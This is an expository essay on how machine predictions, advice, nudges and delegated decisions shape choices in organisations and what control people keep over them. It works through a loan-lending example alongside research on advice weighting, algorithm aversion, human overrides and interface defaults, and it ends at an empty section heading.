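# Machine advice, nudging and decisions in organisations, and the control people believe they keep

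## Who decides when a machine takes part

Organisations use software in varying ways to help decide whom to hire, which payments to block and who gets a loan. In one firm a program gives a manager an estimate, and nothing happens until the manager acts. In another it arranges the manager's screen so that one choice takes less effort than the others. In a third it makes the choice itself, and the manager learns of it afterwards or never. Economists, psychologists, management scholars and lawyers study these arrangements, and much of their work examines how people often still feel in charge after most of the deciding has passed to the machine. Psychologists call it an illusion of control when people believe they have more control than they do. Researchers also disagree about what people should do with the control they keep, because overriding a machine's recommendation or choice sometimes prevents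 a mistake and sometimes causes one.

### A loan, for illustration

Suppose a bank employs a credit officer who works with a default-risk model, a program that takes an applicant's records and estimates the probability that the applicant will not repay. A repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default loses it 50. These numbers are an illustration and come from no actual bank. Write p for the probability of default. On average, a loan then brings in

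10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p,

which is above zero when p is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. Refusing the loan brings in nothing. An applicant with a 10% risk is therefore worth 4 to the bank on average and should get the loan, while an applicant with a 20% risk would cost it 2 and should not.

### The steps of a decision

A programmer could write that rule in a minute, but a lending decision takes much more work. Someone has to collect the applicant's income statements and payment history, turn them into p, and work out that a default costs 50 rather than 30. After the choice to lend, the lender transfers the money and, months later, checks how the loan turned out. The general steps are gathering information, predicting, valuing outcomes, choosing, acting and reviewing.

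A machine can carry out any of these steps. Software can pull the records from a credit bureau, compute p, compare it with 1/6, pay out the money and flag the borrowers who fall behind. It can even do the valuing, in the limited sense of applying values that someone has given it. A machine can also take on several steps at once. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which collect data, predict what is around them and act with no person involved.

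People have long divided decisions up like this. Herbert Simon, a founder of both the study of organisational decisions and the field of artificial intelligence, used three steps: list the alternatives, determine the consequences of each, and compare the consequences. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on what Simon's two fields have in common, contrasts his scheme with accounts in which organisations are less orderly. In the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, problems, solutions and participants drift around an organisation and meet more or less by accident when there is a choice to make. Burgelman found that Intel's strategy had changed long before its managers formally decided to change it. March also thought that people often just look for the rule that fits their role. For example, a credit officer may turn down a casino because the bank does not lend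 to casinos, without predicting the consequences of the loan or valuing them.

These objections seem right as descriptions, but the steps are used here to locate the machine's part, and that doesn't depend much on whether people go through them in order. The Intel case is still a warning that a machine's part in a decision can grow without anyone choosing to expand it, just as the decision itself can move without anyone choosing to move it.

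### Prediction and judgment

Predicting and valuing are the easiest of the six steps to confuse, and Agrawal and his co-authors built a theory on the distinction between them. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, above all about which state of the world holds. They define judgment narrowly, as working out what each action would be worth in each state. A decision maker picks an action x to maximise the expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the uncertain state and u is the payoff. A prediction narrows down θ. Standard decision theory treats u as known, but Agrawal and his co-authors assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering it.

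Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card transaction. If the bank knew for certain whether the transaction was legitimate, the decision would be simple. When there is doubt, the bank also needs to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a fraud through, and better fraud detection does not provide either figure.

The loan works the same way. The model estimates p, while the 10 and the 50 come from judgment. If the bank realises that it can recover more from defaulters than it thought, so that a default loses only 30, the cut-off moves from 1/6 to 1/4. The applicant with a 20% risk now gets the loan, even though the prediction has not changed.

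The simplest version of the theory can be used to work out how much prediction and judgment are each worth without the other. There are two possible states, a safe action with a known payoff S, and a risky action that pays either a high amount R or a low amount r. The decision maker does not know which amount the risky action pays in each state, and thinks the chance of R is v in either one. Without further thought, the safe action looks better. Let R = 10, r = −50, S = 0 and v = 1/2, with the two states equally likely, and suppose for now that prediction is perfect and judgment takes no effort.

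- With neither prediction nor judgment, the decision maker plays safe and gets 0.
- With prediction alone, the result is still 0. Knowing the state is no help to someone who does not know what the risky action pays in it.
- With judgment alone, the decision maker takes the risk only if it pays in both states, which has a chance of 1/4, and so expects 2.5.
- With both, the decision maker takes the risk whenever it pays in the state that actually holds, which has a chance of 1/2, and so expects 5.

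In the full theory, judgment takes time, so the combined value is multiplied by λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), where λ is the chance of working out the payoff in any one period and δ is the discount factor for waiting one period. With λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, the combined value falls from 5 to about 4.5.

In theory, better machine prediction does not always make human judgment more valuable. When judgment is slow, a person without a prediction would think through at most one possible state of the world, and prediction raises the return on thinking because none of it is spent on a state that never arises. When judgment is quick enough that a person without a prediction would also examine the second state whenever the first favoured taking the risk, prediction and judgment become substitutes. In a world of many states, a machine that learns to recognise more of them again raises the return on judgment.

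Radiology is an example of how the division could change a job. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate what a machine might report about a mass in a patient's liver: a 66.6% chance that it is benign, 33.3% that it is malignant and 0.1% that it is not real. Someone still has to judge the value of a biopsy, and of doing nothing, in each case. They leave open whether this should be the radiologist or a doctor later in the process, so the judgment could stay human but move to a different person.

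The theory assumes that only people can exercise judgment, because an AI cannot infer the payoffs people have in mind. That was a reasonable simplification, but it doesn't establish that a person exercises judgment in each decision. A bank that writes payoffs of 10 and 50 into its software has exercised its judgment once, in advance, for every applicant, and the officer at the desk may have none left to exercise.

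A deeper objection is that judgment involves more than finding payoffs. Moser (2021) ties judgment to valuation and empathy and says it has an intrinsic moral dimension. On this view, the danger is that algorithms suppress judgment in management, and perhaps permanently change our morality, while people keep the illusion of control. This is, as the essay says, a "strong thesis", but it identifies something the arithmetic leaves out. An officer who thinks it wrong to refuse a widow over her late husband's debts is not obviously reporting a number that could replace the 50.

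### Advice, nudging and delegated decisions

A machine can take part in a decision at three levels: advice, nudging and delegated decision. Advice is a recommendation or estimate that a person must act on before anything happens, as when the officer's screen shows a risk of 12% and the word "approve". Nudging steers a choice through defaults, order, timing or emphasis while every option stays open. For example, the bank's form might open with "refuse" already ticked for anyone whose risk is above 1/6, and the officer can untick it. A delegated decision takes effect without a person's prior approval. If the software grants every loan with a risk below 1/6 and sends the money, the bank has delegated those decisions, even if the officer may cancel within a week.

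The grades differ in kind as well as in strength. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which players of a game got either "action signals", a form of advice, or "attention signals", which prompted them to think harder without overriding their decisions. Both groups did better than players with no AI support. The action signals improved the immediate decision more, but they replaced the players' own judgment, and one participant admitted they had got lazy and stopped calculating. The attention signals also led to stronger play in later moves.

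Machine advice, nudging and decisions do not form a scale of influence, because a machine that only advises can affect outcomes more than one that decides. If a bank's loan officer accepts the machine's advice on 99 files out of 100, the machine has more influence over the bank's lending than it would if the bank let it decide only the smallest loans.

### Why a single ladder misleads

Engineers have been grading the machine's part since at least the 1970s. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible, so the two engineers looked at ways of sharing the work between operator and computer. Most later writers reproduce a condensed list of their ten levels. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and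 colleagues, 2011) does the same, then criticises it in detail. The right-hand column below matches each level with the three grades.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | None, though their order may nudge |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None: some options are gone |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
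| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advice |
| 6 | Leaves a limited time for a veto, then acts | Delegated decision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Delegated decision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Delegated decision |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Delegated decision |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Delegated decision |

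The upper half of the list is useful because it separates arrangements that the term "delegated decision" lumps together. Nudging, however, has no level of its own, because a pre-ticked box or a well-chosen order of options can accompany level 2 or level 5.

Level 3 raises a worse problem, which Johnson and colleagues state well. Choosing looks like a bigger role than fetching the options, but if whoever fetches them can filter them, and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear who holds the power. A program that shows the credit officer five applicants out of fifty is low on the ladder, yet it has already decided the outcome for the other forty-five.

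Johnson and colleagues also point out that the original table ran to three pages and covered "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied it to whole jobs. How autonomous a system looks then depends on the size of the task being considered, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, the default model is fully autonomous at computing p, but it has no part in lending if an officer does the rest by hand. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

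One solution is to grade each step separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and allows each its own level of automation. A bank then gets four ratings instead of one. It might rate high on acquisition and analysis, medium on decision and low on action, while a second bank might have staff assess applicants by hand and automate only the payments. A single rating could make the two look alike. The model has no separate category for valuing or reviewing, which are also steps worth watching in a bank.

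Which step a machine takes over seems to matter in practice. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment with a dynamic control task, found that automating the decision step lowered people's workload and raised their awareness of the situation but barely improved performance. Researchers dispute whether graded schemes predict such effects in general. In *A Reply to Jamieson and Skraaning (2019)*, Wickens (2020) defended the pattern that more automation helps as long as it works and makes things worse when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the models describe what operators do in complex real systems, and they want research to move beyond constrained, artificial tasks. The two positions are partly compatible, since a pattern can hold in the laboratory and still be of little use in designing a control room.

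EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber of North Carolina State University, in a review of criticisms of the framework, lists the objection that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. This matters more for a bank than for a submarine. If a loan decision is classed as level 5, we know that the officer approved the loan, but not whether the officer was in any position to refuse.

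### The right to decide and the power to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has which information.

The credit officer who signs has formal authority, but if all the officer knows about an applicant is the model's 12%, real authority lies largely elsewhere. Aghion and Tirole used these terms for people. *The Nature of the Artificially Intelligent Firm* (Wagner, 2020) extends them to software by treating AI as a new type of agent within the firm. This is convenient, but a default model has no career and no stake in the bank, and one could equally say that real authority has gone to the people who built it and chose its data.

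Management writers distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a human task, from augmentation, in which people work closely with a machine to perform it. Popular business books tell firms to prefer augmentation. Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Management* that this advice treats a process that unfolds over years as a single choice. A firm does have to choose one or the other for a given task at a given moment. But as managers and a machine work on a task together, they also work out the rules for doing it, and once those rules are good enough, the firm can do the task without the managers.

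Raisch and Krakowski give the example of hiring at JP Morgan Chase. Experienced personnel managers spent a year working with an AI system to find reliable predictors of candidates' performance and remove those that were statistically biased or socially objectionable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates using the resulting criteria. It hoped to make assessments fairer, more consistent and faster, but Raisch and Krakowski report no measured results. The managers had helped set the criteria but no longer took part in assessing individual candidates.

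## How machine advice enters a human decision

Advice from a machine changes nothing until a person acts on it, so its effect depends on how far the person moves towards it. Psychologists measure this with a simple experiment. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the participant covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

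A participant who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, one who adopts it fully has a weight of 1, and one who moves halfway toward it has a weight of 1/2.

In the loan example, the bank should refuse any applicant whose risk of default is above 1/6, or about 16.7%. Suppose the officer reads a file and puts the risk at 10%, then sees the model's estimate of 20%. If the officer gives the model's estimate a weight of w, the final estimate is 10% plus w times 10 percentage points, so the officer refuses the loan only if w is greater than 2/3. A weight that high would be unusual, since *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports from earlier research that people on average move only 30–35% of the way towards advice. An officer with a weight of 1/3 would finish at about 13% and grant the loan.

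The same weight can change the decision on one file and not on another. An officer whose first estimate was 15% would refuse at any weight above 1/3. If both estimates had been below 1/6, no weight between 0 and 1 would have changed the decision. The measure also needs a first estimate, which an officer may never make in practice. If the model's 20% is on the screen when the officer opens the file, nobody can tell how much it influenced the officer.

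### How much weight advice deserves

Suppose that every applicant has a true risk of default, and that the officer and the model both estimate it without bias, so that neither is too high or too low on average. Let the officer's errors have variance σₕ² and the model's errors variance σₘ², and assume for now that the two sets of errors are independent. If the officer puts weight w on the model, the error in the final estimate has variance

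(1 − w)²σₕ² + w²σₘ².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₘ²).

The noisier the officer's estimates are compared with the model's, the more weight the officer should give the model's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 1/2, which is also the usual benchmark for advice from a randomly chosen person.

Suppose the officer's typical error (the standard deviation) is 6 percentage points and the model's is 3. The best weight on the model's estimate is then 36/45, or 0.8, so the officer in the example should finish at 18% and refuse the loan. This weight reduces the officer's typical error to about 2.7 points, slightly better than the model alone. Any weight below 0.6 leaves the officer less accurate than the model. With a weight of 1/3, for example, the officer improves a lot, from 6 points to 4.1, but the bank would still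 do better to use the model's estimate unchanged.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because the officer and the model often read the same payslips. If their errors have correlation ρ, the best weight becomes

w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₘ) / (σₕ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₕσₘ).

If the errors stay at 6 and 3 points and ρ is 1/2, the top and bottom of the fraction are both 27, so the best weight is 1 and the officer's own estimate adds nothing. An officer who wrongly assumes the errors are independent and keeps the weight at 0.8 has a typical error of about 3.2 points, which is worse than the model's 3.

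Researchers call counting the same evidence twice correlation neglect, and it can leave a person worse off than having no advice. Suppose 30% of a group of loan applicants default (odds of 3 to 7), and a clean payment history halves those odds to 3 to 14, a risk of 17.6%. A loan officer who sees the clean history estimates the risk at 17.6% and is about to refuse the loan. The model also puts the risk at 17.6%, because it uses the same group default rate and payment history. If the officer treats the model's estimate as new evidence and halves the odds again, the risk appears to be 9.7%, and the officer grants a loan that loses the bank about 0.6 on average.

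Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this kind of harm occurs. In their theory, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for the person's mistakes in using it. That benefit depends heavily on overlap, the fraction of the machine's information that is redundant given what the person knows.

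- With low overlap, advice helps even a person who neglects correlation.
- With intermediate overlap, advice from a weak model makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong model helps.
- With high overlap, an advised person is never the best choice. The organisation should let the person decide alone until the model is good enough to decide alone.

In all of these cases, a sufficiently capable model eventually does best without the person, assuming that people never get better at using advice. Amin and colleagues stress that such learning would push the point of full automation further away.

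There is some evidence that professionals make these mistakes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

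### Information that the model lacks

A best weight of 0.8 is right on average but can be badly wrong for a particular file. Suppose the officer learns that an applicant's employer will close next month, and the model has no data on closures. The officer now has private information, meaning relevant knowledge that is missing from the model's data. Private information is the most obvious good reason to depart from the machine's recommendation, or override it.

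If the model's typical error on files like this one is 12 points and the officer's is still 6, the best weight for the model's advice falls to 36/180, or 0.2. On ordinary files it is still 0.8. An officer who always uses 0.5 gives the advice too little weight on ordinary files and too much on unusual ones, and on both kinds the typical error is 25% larger than it would be with the best weight.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suspected that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weight the same whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this habit naive advice weighting. In an online experiment, they asked participants to predict demand for 20 products while showing them the algorithm's predictions. The participants tended towards a constant weight,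 which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

Naive advice weighting makes the same person trust a machine too little in ordinary cases and too much in unusual ones, so the usual question of whether people trust machines too much or too little has no single answer. A manager who looked only at the average weight people give the advice might find nothing wrong. A campaign to raise everyone's trust in the algorithm would improve decisions in the ordinary cases but worsen them in the unusual ones.

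Balakrishnan and her co-authors tried two remedies. In their second experiment, they showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked. This cut prediction error by 25%, probably because people can't tell whether their information is private until they know what the algorithm already has. An officer who knows that the model uses income and payment history, but no news about employers, can see that the closure is a reason to override it and that a second look at the payslips is not. In a third experiment, they steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information when they deviated from the algorithm. This cut error by 34%.

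A related proposal applies when the organisation feeds people's judgments into the algorithm. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, a paper in *Management Science*, recommends asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. The officer would then report that the closure adds, say, 15 points, which would raise the model's forecast from 12% to 27%. In the paper's stylised models, this question produces more accurate predictions than asking for a direct forecast does, because people make random errors. The intuition is that the officer's errors in reading the payslips never enter the total.

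Both remedies seem promising, but they rely on people recognising when they have relevant information that the model lacks. In an experiment, the researcher can supply a fact and make sure it is relevant. At work, an officer may notice an applicant's firm handshake and correctly believe that the model lacks this information, but the handshake may predict nothing.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

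There is good evidence that people should usually listen to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. They wanted to know why people so often choose human forecasters anyway, and suspected that people forgive human mistakes more readily than algorithmic ones.

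In the first of five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real former applicants later did. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group practised on 15 applicants and saw how its own forecasts turned out, another saw how the model's forecasts turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

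In this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the human forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same happened in a second task, predicting how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across the five studies, participants who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human forecasts.

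Participants' confidence ratings suggest why seeing the model perform made them less willing to choose it. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human. The evidence is slightly less uniform than the paper's title suggests, because in the first airline study the drop in willingness to choose the model was not statistically significant among people who had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues found a clear effect when they repeated that study with over 1,000 participants.

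Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. They told some participants that the number came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses. The researchers then repeated the exercise with forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

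| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on "other people" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting chart positions of songs | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

The result contradicted specialists' expectations. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted that people would give the human advice more weight, by 14 percentage points. In a further experiment, 75% of participants chose the algorithm as their adviser over another participant.

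However, all the weights in the table are below 1/2. People gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people, but they still gave the nearly perfect advice on the photograph less weight than it deserved. People can therefore show "algorithm appreciation" and still use algorithms too little.

### Why the results differ

Differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no results, chose the model more often than the human forecast. People became averse to the model after seeing it err, and participants in the photograph experiment never saw a model err. Seeing errors doesn't always put people off, though. Logg and colleagues also cite older work by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

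People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Similarly, participants in Dietvorst's studies were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because seeing the model's results made people less willing to choose it even when the rival forecaster was a stranger.

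The experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, which is closer to delegating a decision than to taking advice. Someone could give a model's advice a weight of 0.6 and still refuse to let it make every forecast. Organisations confuse the two when they survey staff about "trust in AI" without saying whether they mean advice or delegated decisions.

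People use advice more sensibly when they can compare the machine's accuracy with their own. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave participants perceptual tasks, such as sorting mammograms and judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, and told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. The typical participant was about 95% accurate on easy items and about 52% accurate on hard ones, barely better than chance. People tended to ignore the algorithm on the easy items and rely on it on the hard ones. If half the items were easy and half hard, the algorithm alone would get 70% right, a typical person alone about 74%, and a typical person who followed the algorithm only on the hard items about 83%.

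That result is more hopeful than an older one that Liang and colleagues describe. In 1986, Arkes and colleagues gave people a rule for predicting which students had won honours, and warned some of them that hardly anyone could beat its 70% accuracy. Most people deviated from the rule and did worse than if they had followed it, and they deviated more when they got feedback. The honours task had no large class of cases on which people could reliably beat the rule, whereas the easy mammograms and dots were such a class. People may be better at noticing that they find a case easy than at accepting that they are worse than a rule on every case.

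The type of error an algorithm makes also affects how people respond to it. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) ran experiments with 901 participants using decision aids that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Some erred on questions that people also found hard, and others on questions that most people found easy. Participants were more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own judgement when the aid made human-like errors. This is a problem for designers, because an aid can help people more if it is right where they go wrong. The aids with less human-like errors did raise participants' accuracy slightly more, but they fell further short of the improvement they could have produced.

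People also override algorithms for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of the machine. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a firm with high-skill workers, who predict better than its algorithm, and low-skill workers, who predict worse. If only the high-skill workers overrode the algorithm, as would be ideal, every override would prove to the boss that the worker was highly skilled, so the low-skill workers would start overriding too. In the only informative equilibrium, they do so some of the time, even though they know the algorithm is probably right. The model makes the strong assumption that workers know their own skill, but it explains why training people to trust an algorithm could fail. Weitzner cites an earlier study that found that patients rate doctors lower when the doctors use computerised recommendations.

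Social pressure can also push people towards the machine. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) proposes that people drop their own judgment partly because algorithms have legitimacy within a workplace, much as people go along with a group. If that is right, conformity encourages people to follow the machine while concern for reputation discourages it, and which is stronger probably depends on the office.

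Over-reliance and under-reliance may therefore need different remedies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that slowing down the interaction between a person and an AI assistant reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Knowing which mistake a person was about to make would help, but the paper's attempts to infer trust from how people interacted with the assistant were not accurate enough for this.

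### Whether overrides improve results

Giving people machine advice they can override often fails to produce the best decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithmic help. People with algorithmic help did best in only 16 of the articles.

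Better-designed algorithms can help people make better decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess had participants make 25 decisions in a simulated hiring task and randomly varied which recommendation algorithm they saw. The most successful algorithm was designed to be useful where people were uncertain, on the assumption that they would follow it only in those cases. People who used it made better decisions than both people without help and the best algorithm working alone. Their theory also allows an algorithm to make no recommendation where the person is likely to know better.

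An organisation already using such a system needs to know whether its people's overrides help. The loan example gives a simple test for one kind of override. If the model recommends refusing ten applicants and the officer lends to them anyway, the bank gains 9 × 10 − 50 = 40 if one defaults and loses 20 if two do. The overrides make money if fewer than one in six of these loans default, but with only ten loans, a single extra default can turn a gain into a loss. When an officer instead refuses someone the model would have accepted, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

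People who override a machine's advice may have little chance to learn from doing so. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* reports on research by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, who argue that people's work setting can prevent them from discovering that a machine decides better. People can then go on overriding it for years without any particular aversion to algorithms.

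The field evidence is on the whole unfavourable to overriding machine advice. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. After the test was introduced, new hires stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner, though these hires should have done at least as well as others if the exceptions had been based on good private information. Length of stay is a narrow measure of a good hire, and managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most overrides reflect superior knowledge.

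Most judges show a similar pattern. Weitzner cites a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendation and 10% did better. Banning overrides would probably improve a court's average decision, but the court would lose whatever the best judges knew. To let only those judges override the algorithm, a court would need many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck.

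*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by about 6% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products in their growth stage. A plausible explanation is that merchants had information the tool lacked, since past sales are a poor guide to a product whose sales are taking off, and a merchant who talks to garages may know why demand is rising. A retailer that looked only at the overall figure would stop its merchants from overriding the tool even for growth-stage products, where overrides increased profitability.

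## How machines steer a choice without making it

A credit officer who sees the model's 20% can decide how much weight to give it. Software can also influence the officer without presenting anything to consider, for instance by making one option take less effort than another or by putting some applicants first in the queue. These methods are forms of nudging. *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) starts from the definition by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea. Under that definition, a nudge must leave every option open, must not significantly change people's economic incentives, and must be easy and cheap to avoid.

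### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if nobody changes it. Suppose the officer puts an applicant's risk at 15%, so that lending is worth 10 − 60 × 0.15 = 1 to the bank. The form opens with "refuse" already ticked, and changing it means writing a justification, which takes effort that the officer counts as a loss of 2. If the officer cares equally about the bank's money and their own effort, lending comes to 1 − 2 = −1, so they leave "refuse" ticked even though they think the bank should make the loan.

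More generally, the officer changes a pre-filled refusal only if 10 − 60p is greater than 2, which means the risk p is below 13.3%. If the form is instead pre-filled with "approve" and refusing takes the same effort, the officer refuses only if 60p − 10 is greater than 2, which means p is above 20%. Every applicant with a risk between 13.3% and 20% therefore gets whichever answer the form's designer pre-filled. If the officer cares half as much about the bank's money as about their own effort, the range widens to between 10% and 23.3%.

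The officer can see the ticked box and knows how to change it, but the form doesn't show who chose the default, why, or how often colleagues change it. The bank's managers can't tell from the records whether the officer agreed with a refusal or just didn't bother to change it.

An effort of 2 arguably breaks Thaler and Sunstein's rule that a nudge must be easy to avoid, since avoiding this default takes more effort than the loan is worth. But defaults can also work when they are easy to change. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that some people stay in their employer's default pension plan because they never look at the form. Even if everyone has to answer, the wording can matter, since people asked which option they reject tend to give different answers on average from people asked which they accept. The loan arithmetic does not cover these people, because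 it assumes that the officer compares the options.

### Ranking and filtering

Ranking changes how much effort it takes to reach an option. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gives the example of search engines. People are free to look through hundreds of thousands of results, but they rarely go beyond the first page or two, and Google gives the most prominent places to sites that pay for them. Users see the ordered list but not how the engine calculated relevance, or which results a different calculation would have put at the top.

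Yeung's other example is predictive policing, in which software picks out the people or places with the highest estimated risk and officials use the results to decide where to inspect first. If they never inspect the people or places rated lowest, they can't find out whether the software was right about them.

Suppose the credit officer has 50 applications and time for 20. If the software lists the largest loans first and the officer works down the list, the 30 people who want the smallest loans have to wait, although the officer could open any of their files. The bank may never have decided to favour large borrowers.

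Filtering goes further by removing options from view. It is a nudge if the officer can bring them back with a "show all" button, but not if the officer can't undo it. A button three menus deep is somewhere in between. The officer can compare the shortlisted applicants carefully and may feel just as free as with the full list, but can't tell from that comparison that the best applicant is missing.

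### Alerts

An alert that only marks a case as needing attention is a nudge. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such alerts, or attention signals, with action signals in an experiment that INSEAD Knowledge describes.

The game was chess, in which software gives highly accurate advice and researchers can measure the quality of every decision. About 300 people from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, the software gave action signals, which showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as critical without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

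Action signals improved the marked move more than attention signals did, but expert players got over 70% of the benefit from the attention signal alone. Less experienced players got less from it, probably because knowing that a position is critical doesn't help much if you can't find the right move.

Attention signals still helped on later moves. But after an action signal, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide once they were on their own again. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect.

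Poulidis and colleagues think that action signals disrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues raise the further possibility that the best move may be best only for someone who can follow it up correctly. If a brilliant move wins 90% of games with the right follow-up and 20% without it, a player who finds the follow-up half the time will win 55%. A simpler move that wins 70% would be better advice. A bank could have the same problem if its software recommended an unusual repayment plan that staff didn't know how to manage.

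These explanations suggest different remedies. If players stop thinking, the software should hold back the answer, but if they can't follow up the best move, it should recommend one they can.

People seem to learn more when a machine holds back the answer. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week field experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. All got alerts at critical positions, and one group could also press a button to reveal the best move. Students without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. Students who had the button pressed it more often over time, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

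People who get alerts can see which cases the software has marked, but not which ones it should have marked and didn't. They may conclude that an unmarked case is safe. If a fraud system flags 2% of payments, staff may check the other 98% less carefully than they would have without it.

### Timing and personalised prompts

A message's effect can depend on when it arrives and who gets it. Mills describes a scheme that texted American high-school students about their applications for financial aid. Students who hadn't started got a reminder to begin, those who had started got one to finish, and those who had finished got one to check that they had all the extra documents. The scheme needed only a short computer script and an automated text system, which the school districts already had.

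Employers have begun to use prompts like these on their staff. Nyman's *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges* quotes a McKinsey article that recommends "smart AI coaching", in which software combines several sources of data to choose a prompt for each employee at a given moment. The paper also cites the best-known case of such prompts going wrong, in which Uber drew criticism in 2016 for using nudge theory to get its drivers to work longer hours.

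An employee who gets such a prompt sees a suggestion, perhaps a helpful one. The prompt need not show which data triggered it, what other employees received or what result it was meant to produce. A driver about to log off might treat a message showing how close they are to an earnings target as information. They would not recognise it as an attempt to keep them driving unless they knew that it appears mainly when people are about to log off.

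### Fixed nudges and hypernudges

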